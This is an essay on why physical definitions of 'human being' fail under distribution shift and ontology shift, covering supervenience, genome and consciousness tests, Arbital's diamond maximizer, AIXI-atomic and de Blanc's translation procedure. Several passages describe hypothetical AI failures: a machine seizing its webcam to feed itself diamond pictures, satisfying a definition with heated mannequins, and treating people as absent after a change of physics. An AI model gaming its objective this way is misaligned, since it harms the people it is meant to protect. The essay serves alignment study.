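# Defining "human being" in terms of physics, and why such definitions fail in new cases

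## Levels of description, ontologies and distribution shift

A physical definition of "human being" would be a rule, stated in terms of atoms or quantum fields, that picks out every human being and nothing else. The idea comes up in the philosophical debate about reduction, which is over whether the facts of biology or psychology can be restated in the language of physics. It also comes up in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Anyone who instructs a machine to protect human beings has to settle which things in the machine's model of the world the instruction refers to.

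A definition of "human being" in terms of physics can fail when someone applies it to a case its author never considered, or when scientists replace the description of the world that it relies on. Such definitions are appealing because human bodies consist of atoms, physicists have tested the laws of atoms very thoroughly, and a definition in those terms seems to leave no room for personal judgment.

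### One person at four levels

We can describe a 70 kg man as a person who has a name, a job, a bad knee and opinions about his neighbours.

He can also be described as a population of cells. Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues (2023), in *The human cell count and size distribution*, estimated that a reference man of this weight has about 36 trillion cells of some 400 types, including about 29 trillion blood cells without a nucleus. A 60-kg woman has about 28 trillion cells, and a ten-year-old child about 17 trillion. These numbers are rough, and for some cell types published counts differ by as much as a factor of 20. Counting a man's cells also requires some prior idea of what belongs to him. The 36 trillion excludes the bacteria that live in and on him, which are roughly as numerous as his own cells, and a cell count also leaves out the 25 kg or so of him that is water, protein and mineral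 outside any cell.

The Davidson Institute, an Israeli science-education organization, estimates that a man's body contains about 6.7 × 10²⁷ atoms. That is roughly 190 trillion atoms per cell. Little in this atomic description is specific to one man or to humans. Carbon, oxygen, hydrogen and nitrogen account for 99% of the atoms in a human body, according to *Percentage of atoms in the human body (wet weight)*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological measurements.

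In quantum field theory, even atoms are not basic. A field is, roughly, something that has a value at every point of space, and particles are excitations of fields, a little like ripples on a pond. Art Hobson's *There are no particles, there are only fields* (2012) quotes the physicist Frank Wilczek, who holds that all electrons are excitations of one electron field that fills all space and time. The electrons in the man and in his chair are therefore excitations of the same field, and only the pattern of excitations distinguishes him from the chair. Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that today's theory itself specifies the energies at which it applies, and that it will stay accurate within the range physicists have tested. This leaves room for a deeper theory.

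*Levels of Description and Levels of Reality*, by the philosopher Christian List (2022), defines a level of description as a particular system of concepts and categories. List gives reasons not to rank levels, such as the four here, by the size of their objects. A slab of marble is not on a higher level than the pieces of marble in it, and an organism has both physical and biological properties, so it can't be assigned to a single level. One way to make the definition precise is to group all the possible states of the world separately for each level, putting two states in the same group if they count as the same at that level. If one water molecule in the man's foot had been slightly to the left, the atomic description would differ, but the description of him as a person would not. A level is higher than another if its grouping is strictly coarser. Some levels are not comparable. Biology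 and geology, for example, may both be higher than physics without either being higher than the other.

### Supervenience, and what it leaves open

Supervenience is the relation between levels that matters most here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines it this way: a set of properties A supervenes on a set B if and only if no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. For example, two tables cannot differ in solidity without differing in atomic structure (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Donald Davidson brought the term into the philosophy of mind in 1970, when he wrote that mental characteristics depend in this way on physical ones. Nearly everyone accepts some version of the claim, including dualists, who think that mind and matter are different things. Dualists and their opponents disagree about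 whether only the laws of nature rule out a mental difference without a physical one, or whether such a difference is impossible in a stronger sense.

Some facts about an object depend on the physics of things outside it. If a perfect forger copies an El Greco down to the last molecule, the arrangement of colours must match the original because it depends only on the paint. But the copy still wasn't painted by El Greco, and its price can differ. Similarly, whether a woman is somebody's sister depends on things outside her body. The claim that everything about a person depends on physics is therefore most plausible when it refers to the physics of the whole world, including its past. A definition based only on the physics of an individual body may leave out relevant facts.

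If we grant the claim in that form, then in List's terms any two states in the same group at the level of physics are also in the same group at the level of persons. There is then a function from complete physical states to facts about persons, so the complete physical state determines where the human beings are, if that question has an answer at all. A physical definition seems easy to get from such a function.

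The step fails partly for a logical reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even when A supervenes on B as a matter of logic, some B-property is sure to entail each A-property only if one may build new B-properties without limit, by joining old ones with "and", "or" and "not" infinitely many times and by generalising over them. For "human being", this would mean joining with "or" every complete physical arrangement that amounts to a world with a human being at a given place. The result would be true but useless, because nobody could write it down. Worse, nobody could compile it without first knowing which arrangements belong on the list, which is what the definition was supposed to tell us.

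Supervenience does not guarantee a short definition, as a toy calculation shows. A strip of 20 squares, each black or white, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible patterns. If a concept is any way of answering yes or no for each pattern, there are 2^1,048,576 concepts, and all of them supervene on the colours of the squares. But descriptions of up to a million binary digits can define fewer than one in 2^48,000 of these concepts. For nearly all the rest, the shortest definition is hardly shorter than the full table of answers. "Human being" is surely easier to define than a concept drawn at random. People recognise one another quickly and with brains of limited size, so some compact procedure works for the usual cases. Supervenience does not settle whether a compact rule exists in the vocabulary of physics, or whether such a rule would keep working in unusual cases.

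List describes a stricter notion of reduction as translation, in which one language reduces to another if some function assigns to every sentence of the first an equivalent sentence of the second and preserves the logical relations between sentences. Such a reduction would turn "there is a human being in the room" into a sentence of physics. But philosophers still dispute whether even chemistry translates into physics in this way, and chemistry is much closer to physics than talk of persons is.

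A few authors doubt supervenience itself. *Supervenience* in the sense above only describes a pattern in how things vary together, and many philosophers now use "grounding" to explain what makes the pattern hold. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) goes further and questions the basis for believing that the large depends on the small. It traces this belief to everyday observations, such as that cloth consists of threads, but quantum theory has already shown that everyday intuitions do not always hold at very small scales. If this doubt is justified, a definition of "human being" by its smallest parts is even harder to defend, but such definitions have problems even for people who fully accept supervenience.

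### Ontology, extension and referent

In AI research, an *ontology* is the kinds of things and properties that an agent or theory uses to describe the world. A chemist's ontology includes atoms and bonds, while a field theorist's includes fields. One agent can use several ontologies at once. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, predicts that a realistic machine would have a map with many levels, so it would reason about an aeroplane in terms of wings for aerodynamics problems and in terms of atoms for chemistry problems.

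The *extension* of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. The *intended referent* of a word is what the people who use or teach it mean to pick out. A *learned concept* is whatever in a trained system classifies some cases as human beings and others as not. It has its own extension, which we hope matches the intended referent. Training can test the match only on the training cases, and two concepts may have the same members among everything examined so far but different members elsewhere.

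### Three changes that break a definition

**Distribution shift** is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it later handles, while the description of the world stays the same. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives the example of a diagnostic model that works on data from one hospital but does poorly at another, where the patients or equipment differ.

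An invented example from an online discussion of the problem makes the mechanism plain. Someone trains a program to label small pictures as "cat" or "dog", but all the cats in the training pictures are black and all the dogs are white. The program ends up sorting by colour. Its training score is perfect. Then white cats and black dogs arrive. With two kinds of animal fixed by the training labels and two left open, exactly four rules fit the data:

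| Rule for the label "cat" | Black cat | White dog | White cat | Black dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cat | cat | dog | cat | dog |
| Anything black | cat | dog | dog | cat |
| Only black cats | cat | dog | dog | dog |
| Anything except a white dog | cat | dog | cat | cat |

The training pictures give no reason to prefer one row over another. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes it as the existence of several models that are equally accurate on familiar data but differ in other ways, such as their accuracy on unfamiliar data. The program's ontology does not change in the example. If each picture has 100 by 100 pixels and 24 bits of colour per pixel, it is a string of 240,000 bits, and a picture of a white cat was always one of the strings the program could take as input, even though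 it had never been given one.

**Ontology shift** is a change in how the world is described. Suppose someone defines human beings as certain arrangements of indivisible atoms, and physicists then discover nuclei and electrons, and later fields. No new sort of person has appeared, but the definition refers to indivisible atoms, which the new description does not contain. Someone must therefore work out what the old words should refer to in the new ontology. Peter de Blanc has studied a mathematical version of this task. The description can also change without new physics, if a machine finds a more efficient way to represent things it already knows about. According to Arbital, this is likely to cause trouble long before new physics does.

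Preventing failure requires different safeguards for the two kinds of shift. Against distribution shift, engineers can keep the surroundings familiar or add an alarm that goes off when the inputs stop resembling the training data. That alarm may not go off during an ontology shift, because the camera images can be exactly the same before and after. In that case, the system lacks a way to rebind the old definition, that is, to attach it to the right things in the new description.

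In **strong search**, a capable system looks for things that satisfy the definition, so it selects unusual cases rather than meeting them by accident. In Arbital's example, the makers of a machine want it to produce diamonds, so they have it maximise pictures of diamonds on its webcam. The easiest solution is to take control of the webcam and feed it pictures. If "human being" were defined by appearance and body heat, a system could similarly satisfy the definition with heated mannequins.

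This kind of search also makes small error rates less reassuring. A test for human beings that wrongly passes one candidate object in a million may be good enough for objects encountered at random. But a system that searches through a billion candidates will find about a thousand that wrongly pass, and if some of those are easier to make or look after than people are, the search will tend to favor them.

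### What a machine would need

A person who hears "protect the human beings in this building" relies on a concept of "human being" shared with the speaker. A machine needs a counterpart to that concept in its own model, perhaps a variable or a pattern of activity in a neural network, that its planning can refer to. If the counterpart actually tracks upright figures in clothing, the machine will protect mannequins and overlook a patient lying under a sheet, even if it follows the order faithfully.

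Arbital points out that the safeguard of having a machine ask its programmers whenever it is unsure requires the machine to be able to find them. If its instructions describe them as things made of carbon atoms and its current model contains only quantum fields, it faces the same problem in deciding what counts as a programmer.

Philosophers and AI researchers have offered five kinds of answer to what should fix the meaning of "human being" for such a machine. The first is physical makeup, meaning the particles, fields or genes that human bodies share. The second is organisation, meaning how the parts work together, whatever they are made of. The third relies on natural categories. On this view, any accurate model of the world would contain a category for human beings, and the task is to locate it. The fourth is for a teacher to point at examples and let the word cover whatever is relevantly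 like them. The fifth is that the old meaning may not settle cases that differ enough from the familiar ones, and people will then have to choose how to extend it.

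## Defining a human being by particles, fields or genes

Physicists have given exact definitions to some everyday words. People used to tell solids from liquids by touch, but a few measurements are now enough. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (Tegmark, 2015) defines a solid as a substance whose viscosity is effectively infinite. Any other substance is a fluid, and a fluid is a liquid if its compressibility and diffusivity are small. The test gives the same answer whoever runs it. A definition of "human being" that worked the same way would be very useful, especially to a machine that did not grow up among people.

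Physics also appeals because it seems to leave nothing out. Tegmark argues that if a person's particles obey the known laws of physics, a soul has no effect on what that person does. If a soul did move the person's particles, physicists could measure the forces it exerted and treat it as another physical thing. Tegmark therefore assumes that a brain is conscious and a pillow is not because of how their particles are arranged. A dualist who thinks that minds have no effect on matter could still disagree, but few people would want the definition of "human being" to depend on something that has no effect on anything.

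If "human being" has a definite extension, supervenience guarantees that some physical condition separates human beings from everything else, but it does not provide a way to find that condition.

### Goals stated over particle arrangements

Tegmark (2014) argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that, of the goals we could program today, only those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the arrangement of particles, are guaranteed to remain defined as a machine becomes very capable. A machine that improves itself will also improve its model of the world, and the better model may contain nothing that the old goal refers to. Suppose its makers tell it to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of people, which includes no souls, so its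 goal becomes undefined. Tegmark thinks that the goal "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" could become undefined in the same way.

Quantum effects aside, a fully defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But physics may not have a well-defined end of time, and an arrangement reached earlier would usually not last. Someone would also have to say which arrangement is best, and a function that scored them all would have to cover more than a googolplex (10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰). Most arrangements contain no stars, planets or people, so nobody has experience to judge them by.

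Tegmark lists some quantities that a machine could probably maximise without ambiguity, including the computing capacity of the universe, the amount of consciousness in it, and the fraction of all matter that is in the form of a particular organism, "say humans or E-Coli". None of these looks like something we should want maximised. Humans appear to be a historical accident and are not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so a machine with such a goal could probably get closer to it by eliminating us. Tegmark does not solve the problem of finding a goal that is both definable and desirable.

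His guarantee holds only if the machine's later physics still includes particles. His list also assumes that "in the form of a human" can be defined in terms of particle arrangements. He says only that this appears likely, and he doesn't give the definition. People have proposed, or could easily propose, several definitions.

### Chemical composition

The simplest definition might require hydrogen, oxygen, carbon and nitrogen, which supply nearly all of a human body's atoms, along with calcium, phosphorus and other elements, in roughly human proportions. A sealed drum of water, fat, protein and minerals in the right amounts would meet this definition. A newborn baby might not, because about three-quarters of a newborn is water, compared with about 60% of an adult man. Widening the range to include babies would also include many other mammals. No range that includes humans would exclude the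 drum, because it differs from a person in how its atoms are arranged. Ice, water and steam also consist of the same atoms, and Tegmark makes the general point that the arrangement distinguishes a solid from a liquid or a gas.

Defining a particular man by a list of his atoms fails within weeks, because his body replaces many of them while he remains the same man. Suppose he contains 42 litres of water, takes in and loses 2.5 litres a day, and the new water mixes evenly with the old. Half of the original water is gone after about 12 days, and about 0.3% is left after 100 days. Other atoms take longer to leave, and some of those in his teeth hardly leave at all. Quantum theory makes such a list even less promising, because swapping two atoms of the same kind in the same state makes no physical difference.

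### A region in the space of arrangements

If the arrangement matters, a definition can refer to it directly. Three numbers give the position of each of the man's atoms and three more give its velocity, so about 4 × 10²⁸ numbers describe him completely, at least in classical physics. We can think of him as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and of human beings as a region in such spaces.

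Someone still has to say where the region lies, and including every arrangement of atoms close to one man's doesn't pick out human beings. Suppose we measure closeness by the root mean square distance the atoms have moved, weighted by mass. If the man raises an arm that weighs 4 kg, so that its parts move by half a metre, the distance is about 12 cm. If an injury shifts the atoms in one gram of his brainstem by a millimetre, the distance is about four thousandths of a millimetre, and he may well stop breathing and die. By this measure, raising an arm changes him some 30,000 times as much as the fatal injury does, so a region wide enough to let him move also includes his corpse. It excludes a ten-year-old girl, because she has less than half as many cells and therefore too few atoms to be a point in the same space.

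We could repair the region by allowing large differences in posture and size and hardly any in the brainstem. But a physicist would need physiology, the knowledge of what each part does for the rest, to tell which tissue matters. Once the definition includes enough of this knowledge, it is a definition by organisation, written in a very long-winded notation. It would still exclude any person built from other materials, if there could be one.

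### A human genome

Genes look more promising, because they are physical, compact and specific to a species. A genome test counts anything that contains a human genome as a human being. Most of a person's cells have no nucleus, so we can't require every cell to contain the genome, but we can require that some do.

In February 1951, doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her. She died that October, but the cells kept dividing, doubling about once a day, and laboratories around the world still grow them under the name HeLa. Far more HeLa cells have now been grown than her body ever contained. They have human DNA, but nobody thinks that a flask of them is a human being or that emptying the flask kills someone.

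A stricter genome test could exclude HeLa cells as abnormal, since they have 76 to 80 chromosomes where most human cells have 46, and they carry DNA from the virus that caused the cancer. But a test that required exactly 46 chromosomes would also exclude people with Down syndrome, most of whom have 47, and it would still admit a dish of ordinary skin cells. No tolerance gets both kinds of case right, because the genome shows whether tissue is human, and a person's blood sample is human tissue just as much as the person is. We can't count people by their genomes either, because identical twins would then be one person. A fertilised egg also passes the test, and people disagree about whether it should.

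Biologists have disagreed about whether HeLa cells belong to our species. Discover's *No Longer Human* describes how the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen and his colleague Virginia Maiorana proposed classifying them as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*. Van Valen argued that HeLa cells live in a very different niche from ours, do not mate with humans and evolve separately. The marine biologist Richard Strathmann independently suggested that many cancer cell lines had likewise become single-celled organisms. Other biologists objected that survival in a petri dish is artificial and has little to do with evolution in nature. Van Valen replied that parks and cities are artificial too, and that organisms adapt to them. The proposal never caught on, partly because the chromosomes of HeLa cells are so unstable.

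Both sides knew that the cells had human DNA and abnormal chromosomes. They disagreed about whether to classify the cells by ancestry, mating or way of life, and a more exact reading of the genome would not have settled that question.

### Physical signatures of a conscious system

A definition could instead use the physical properties of a mind rather than those of a body. Tegmark conjectures that conscious matter, which he calls "perceptronium", is a state of matter, like a liquid. He proposes that a conscious system must store a lot of information, process a lot of it, depend mainly on its own internal dynamics, and not consist of nearly independent parts. A diesel generator, for instance, runs quite independently but fails the test because it stores very little information.

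The condition about parts comes from integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. Tegmark, in his version, cuts a system in two where the halves share the least information, and calls the amount they share Φ. For a grid of 2,500 small magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, Φ is zero at very high temperatures, when every magnet points at random, and one bit near absolute zero, when they all point the same way. At temperatures in between, it reaches about 50 bits.

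Brains are harder to define by their integration. In a standard model of memory, Tegmark finds that 10¹¹ neurons yield only about 37 bits of integrated information, far less than a moment of experience seems to contain. Quantum mechanics allows many more ways to divide a system into parts, and no state of any system then has more than about a quarter of a bit. He takes this as a reason to change the definition of integration or add another principle to it.

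IIT starts from six supposed features of all experience, such as its unity, and derives from them a procedure that can be applied to any patch of matter. The procedure measures how much the patch's present state reveals about its immediate past and future, beyond what its parts reveal separately. According to the theory, a patch is conscious only if it scores higher than every patch that overlaps it. Another quantity, also written Φ, gives the amount of consciousness.

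In *Integrated information theory*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) are sympathetic to the theory but conclude that its measure, Φ, is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. The formula needs the probability of the next state given only the present state. In most descriptions of a brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones, so the formula has no unique input. They add that the theory assumes discrete units and time steps, and would have to be recast in terms of continuous fields to fit fundamental physics. They are agnostic about whether anyone can repair the theory.

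Experiments don't fill the gap. Researchers can send a magnetic pulse into the brain and score how varied the electrical response is. The score, called the perturbational complexity index, is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and doctors use it to assess brain-injured patients. But Barrett and colleagues call it a proxy for Φ, much as GDP is a proxy for living standards, and other theories of consciousness may explain the results equally well.

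A large study also tested IIT against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. According to idw's press release *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025), the results challenge core assumptions of both theories. In *No Support Beyond Reach*, Chis-Ciure (2026) reads at least part of the study more narrowly. He argues that the study's third prediction concerned connections at the back of the brain and did not test IIT's mathematical core. He holds that a successful prediction supports only what its failure would have damaged, so a success here would not have supported the mathematical core either.

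Even a complete theory of consciousness would not pick out human beings. It would presumably include dogs, and it would exclude a woman under general anaesthesia. A threshold on Φ might include stranger things, since a grid of inactive logic gates can have any Φ, however high, if it is large enough. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would have only an unchanging experience of empty space. That may make IIT less absurd, but the grid would still pass the threshold.

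Requiring both a human genome and consciousness excludes the dogs and the HeLa cells. But a combined test also excludes everyone whom either test excludes, so the anaesthetised woman still fails. Requiring the capacity for consciousness instead would include her, but the definition would then have to specify which changes count as waking up and which as building a new conscious system. That again raises the question of how the parts work together.

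### Which atoms are the man?

Even if one of these tests worked, there would be too many candidates to apply it to. The philosopher Peter Unger raised this problem in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Many* gives David Lewis's version. A cloud is a swarm of droplets that thins out gradually at the edges. Many slightly different sets of droplets qualify equally well as the cloud, so there seem to be either many clouds or none.

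A man has edges of this kind too, because he is always shedding skin and sweat. Suppose just 100 atoms are neither clearly part of him nor clearly not. Each can be in or out, which gives 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, sets of atoms that are candidates for being him, nearly 200 times the number of atoms in his body. About 10²⁹ of these sets include exactly 50 of the doubtful atoms, so they are the same size. That matters to Unger, who insists in *The Mental Problems of the Many* that this is not the old puzzle of how many grains make a heap. Swapping a doubtful atom on the left for one on the right keeps the number of atoms the same and gives a new candidate that is just as good.

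If a physical definition counts one of these sets as a human being, there is no good reason to exclude the others. Unger at first concluded that there are no people. Some philosophers accept that every occupied room holds millions of people, and others hold that it is a brute fact which set makes up an object. Lewis suggested that we ordinarily count almost identical things as one. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a house with its attached garage is not almost identical to the house without it, yet there is only one house. The same difficulty arises for a man with an artificial leg.

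IIT would offer a principled answer, since it allows only the highest-scoring of several overlapping patches to be conscious. But nobody can calculate the scores, and the highest-scoring patch might be part of a brain rather than a whole person. Unger now finds it tolerable to say that he has billions of bodies, but absurd to say that billions of thinkers are sitting where he is. He suggests that this counts against the view that people are wholly physical. Materialists have replied to him, but the overlapping patches are a problem for a definition even if his conclusion is wrong.

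This problem is limited in practice. A machine that keeps the man safe also keeps all the candidates safe. But to count human beings, it needs a rule for treating overlapping candidates as one, and people adopt such a rule because it suits the way they count.

### A complete list

A human being could also be defined by an infinite list, joined by "or", of every physical arrangement that amounts to a world with a human being in it. None of the counterexamples above refutes this definition. If the facts about people supervene on physics and the entries are correct, no new case can fall outside the list.

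A definition that lists arrangements of particles would be too long to write down. The number of possible arrangements is about a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and Tegmark puts the number of particles in the universe at 10⁸⁹. Each particle would have to store 100 billion digits just to record the number of arrangements digit by digit.

Even with more storage, the compiler would still have to decide which arrangements of particles count as human beings. A man sitting in a chair is easy to classify. For a frozen body that future doctors might revive, physics can give the position of every atom but can't settle whether the body is a human being, so the compiler must already have a way of deciding.

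The compiler also can't fill in some entries and expect them to determine the rest. If someone labels a million of the 1,048,576 patterns on the strip of 20 squares, 48,576 remain, and 2^48,576 different complete lists agree with every label. We expect similar patterns to get similar labels, but then the remaining labels depend on how we measure similarity. A bad measure can be very misleading. If we measure similarity by how far each atom has moved, a man with his arm raised is further from his former self than his corpse is.

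A physicalist might instead specify a judge by describing a sensible woman's brain atom by atom. An arrangement of particles would then count as a human being if that brain would answer "yes" on being shown it. This definition is finite and uses only physical terms, but the physical description only identifies whom to ask. Her answers determine what counts as a human being, so a mannequin counts if she mistakes it for a person. When she meets a case she has never thought about, she will have to decide whether it counts.

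## What happens to a physical definition when the physics changes

Even if a definition of "human being" in terms of atoms gets every case right in a world made of the atoms it describes, it can fail after an ontology shift, when a new physics describes the world in different basic terms. Most work on this failure uses diamonds as its example, because they are much easier to define than people.

In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He measures the amount of diamond by counting carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. Because the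 goal doesn't involve human values, a machine's failure to pursue it can't be blamed on their complexity.

Even this definition counts some carbon that isn't diamond. Each molecule of neopentane, a gas at room temperature, has five carbon atoms, and the central one is bonded to the other four, so the definition counts that atom as diamond. But only a fifth of the carbon in neopentane counts, compared with nearly all the carbon in a diamond, so a program that maximises the count should still make diamonds. We can treat the definition as good enough and ask what else could go wrong.

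### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital separates two difficulties. The first is an unknown substrate, where we don't know what diamonds ultimately consist of. A carbon nucleus contains protons, protons consist of quarks, and quarks may consist of something nobody has discovered. The second is an unknown representation, where we may know exactly what diamonds are but can't find them in the machine's model of the world. A companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, compares the first to an unknown territory and the second to an unknown map.

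In the tutorial's example, a programmer looks at a machine's model and sees only ones and zeroes. She holds graphite, carbon nanotubes and a diamond up to the webcam and notes which parts of the model respond. When the machine later reorganises its model to save computing time, she has to start again.

Both difficulties apply to "human being". A definition in terms of indivisible atoms runs into the substrate problem once atoms turn out to have parts. The representation problem would remain even if physics were complete, because a machine could contain more information about anatomy than any doctor has while its programmers had no idea which of its billions of numbers referred to people. The substrate problem is easier to state formally, so the tutorial works through it first.

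### An agent whose hypotheses contain only atoms

The example adapts AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could generate its sensor data, including a reward signal, from its actions. Simpler programs start with a higher probability, and new data raise the probability of the programs that predicted them. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward. It can maximise a number that arrives through its sensors, but we can't simply tell it to maximise diamonds, because its hypotheses are arbitrary programs. One of them may predict every webcam image correctly without giving us any way to determine from it how many diamonds there are.

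The tutorial therefore restricts the hypotheses. Each one is a simulated universe of classical atoms, as physicists might have described it around 1910, with up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles. All the simulations use one format, in which every atom has a number for its element and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is number 6, so the agent measures diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s. The tutorial calls this agent AIXI-atomic. To simplify the agent's task, the tutorial assumes that the simulated laws reproduce everything physicists had observed by the time the agent was built, even if some of the laws look contrived, and that the agent knows how light in a simulated universe would show up in its webcam data.

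In a universe of classical atoms, this should work. For each possible action, the agent counts the diamond in every hypothetical future, weights the counts by probability and adds them up.

Then the agent sees experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A physicist would give up the idea of indivisible atoms, but AIXI-atomic can't, because all its hypotheses describe classical atoms and evidence only moves probability among them. However, a universe of classical atoms can contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the agent's webcam, and this hypothesis fits all the data.

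This hypothesis is probably the simplest one available to the agent, though it seems silly to us. The agent measures simplicity by the length of a description, and describing a computer and its program takes relatively few words, however large the computer is. The alternative is to add a special exception to the atomic laws for every surprising measurement, and the list of exceptions would never stop growing.

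According to this hypothesis, the diamonds in a jeweller's window are patterns in the computer's memory. The agent applies its rule to the atoms of the outer universe, where the computer stands, and finds no 6s that correspond to the jeweller's diamonds, so those diamonds add nothing to the score. AIXI-atomic will choose its actions for their expected effect on diamonds in the outer universe, and according to the tutorial, it isn't obvious what the agent would then do.

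Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough to fix this. Suppose the agent is 99.9999% sure that it lives in a quantum universe, but its rule finds no 6s there and returns zero. The remaining 0.0001% goes to the universe with the giant computer. If an action would lead to D units of diamond in that outer universe, its expected score is

0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × D.

The agent chooses the action with the largest D. It would make the same choice even if the probability of the giant computer were one in a trillion, because that would shrink every score by the same factor. An agent can therefore be almost certain of the correct physics and still act as if that physics were false. Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon.

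### People in place of diamonds

We can replace the rule that counts diamonds with one that searches the list of atoms for living human beings. Suppose this rule makes no mistakes in a classical universe. After the quantum experiments, the machine's best hypothesis is that we all exist in the memory of the giant computer. The atoms of that memory are not arranged like human bodies, so the rule finds nobody. If the machine's job is to protect the people in a building, it will treat the building as empty, even though its webcam shows a crowd and it can predict what those people will do next.

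A rule that forbids any action that lowers the number of human beings fails in the same way. If the count is zero before and after any action, the rule allows the machine to do anything to us.

Arbital compares this to the despair that some people feel when they learn that everyone is made of atoms. Human feelings attach to the brain's way of representing people, and a mental picture of atoms doesn't trigger them. But most people who accept physics still love their children, presumably because they never identified their children as arrangements of fundamental atoms and so had nothing to redefine.

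The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the Arbital article that the problem is an artefact of the diamond example. In his view, diamonds are so simple that people are tempted to write out a model of the world by hand and specify what a diamond is in it. He considers this a dead end, and he expects that a concept learned from perception would adjust by itself when the physics changed. The tutorial also treats the problem as a reason to avoid goals that programmers write out by hand. So even if Christiano is right about other ways to give a machine a goal, a definition of "human being" in terms of atoms is the kind that both he and the tutorial reject.

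Rewriting the definition in terms of quantum fields would avoid the particular failure of AIXI-atomic. Chemists still use models of atoms and bonds with great success, but AIXI-atomic failed because its rule looked for fundamental atoms and found none. A rule that looks for fundamental fields will fail in the same way if a deeper theory has none, even if Carroll is right that quantum field theory will stay accurate within the range physicists have tested.

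### Replacing the old terms

The sensible response to learning nuclear physics is to redefine a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and its electrons, and to change the counting rule to match. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and says that no general formula for it is known.

Some cases may not need a general formula. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, argues that the problem is a collection of problems, some much easier than others. In the easiest, a bridge law links a term in the old theory to a term in the new one, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. If we had a bridge law for each kind of atom in the old definition of "human being", we could replace the terms one at a time and leave the rest of the definition unchanged. Pärnpuu expects the move to quantum physics to be harder, because things behave so differently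 at the quantum level that replacing a category with a more detailed one would not be enough.

Even a simple change of theory can force a decision about what a definition includes. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but about 1.1% have seven and about one in a trillion has eight. Arbital suggests that a program could find carbon in a new model by looking for a structure with six particles of one type, six of another and six of a third. This leaves out atoms with seven or eight neutrons. If an atom counts as diamond only when it and its four neighbours all fit the description, about 5% of the atoms in an ordinary diamond fail. Yudkowsky's definition includes atoms with extra neutrons because it allows any number of them. If the old theory had no neutrons, we can't use it to work out which version its users meant.

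Similarly, we may treat people as wholes at first and then learn that minds depend on brain regions and separate abilities, some of which chimpanzees share. Once we redefine "person" in terms of these parts, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, whether or not we intended it to.

### De Blanc's translation

Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), proposed a procedure for finding the translation automatically. His models have a finite number of hidden states, such as positions in a corridor. At each step the agent acts, and the model moves to a state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation with a probability that depends on the new state.

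For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has the tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model has T₁ˣ and A₁.

The agent's goal is a utility function U, which assigns a number to each state of the old model. To extend it to the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ (phi) from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can divide a new state among several old ones by giving each a probability. The utility of a new state s is then an average over the old states r:

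U_new(s) = Σ φ(r given s) × U(r).

Mathematicians call this U composed with φ. In effect, the agent asks which old states a new state resembles and values it accordingly.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical, φ should match their states nearly one to one. He adds a map from old states back to new ones, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. If the two maps are good, translating a new state into the old model with φ, taking a step there, and translating the result back with φ⁻¹ should give nearly the same prediction as taking the step in the new model. The same should hold in reverse, starting from an old state, and both models should predict similar observations.

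To measure how far apart two predictions are, he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities of the outcomes are p₁, p₂ and so on, and a prediction gives them q₁, q₂ and so on, the divergence is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ).

The divergence is zero when the prediction is exactly right. Suppose a door is certain to be open. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction that gives this a probability of 50% has a divergence of 1 bit, a prediction of 25% has 2 bits, and a prediction of 0% has an infinite divergence. The measure therefore penalizes a translation very heavily for ruling out something the other model predicts.

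The procedure adds the divergences over all starting states and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

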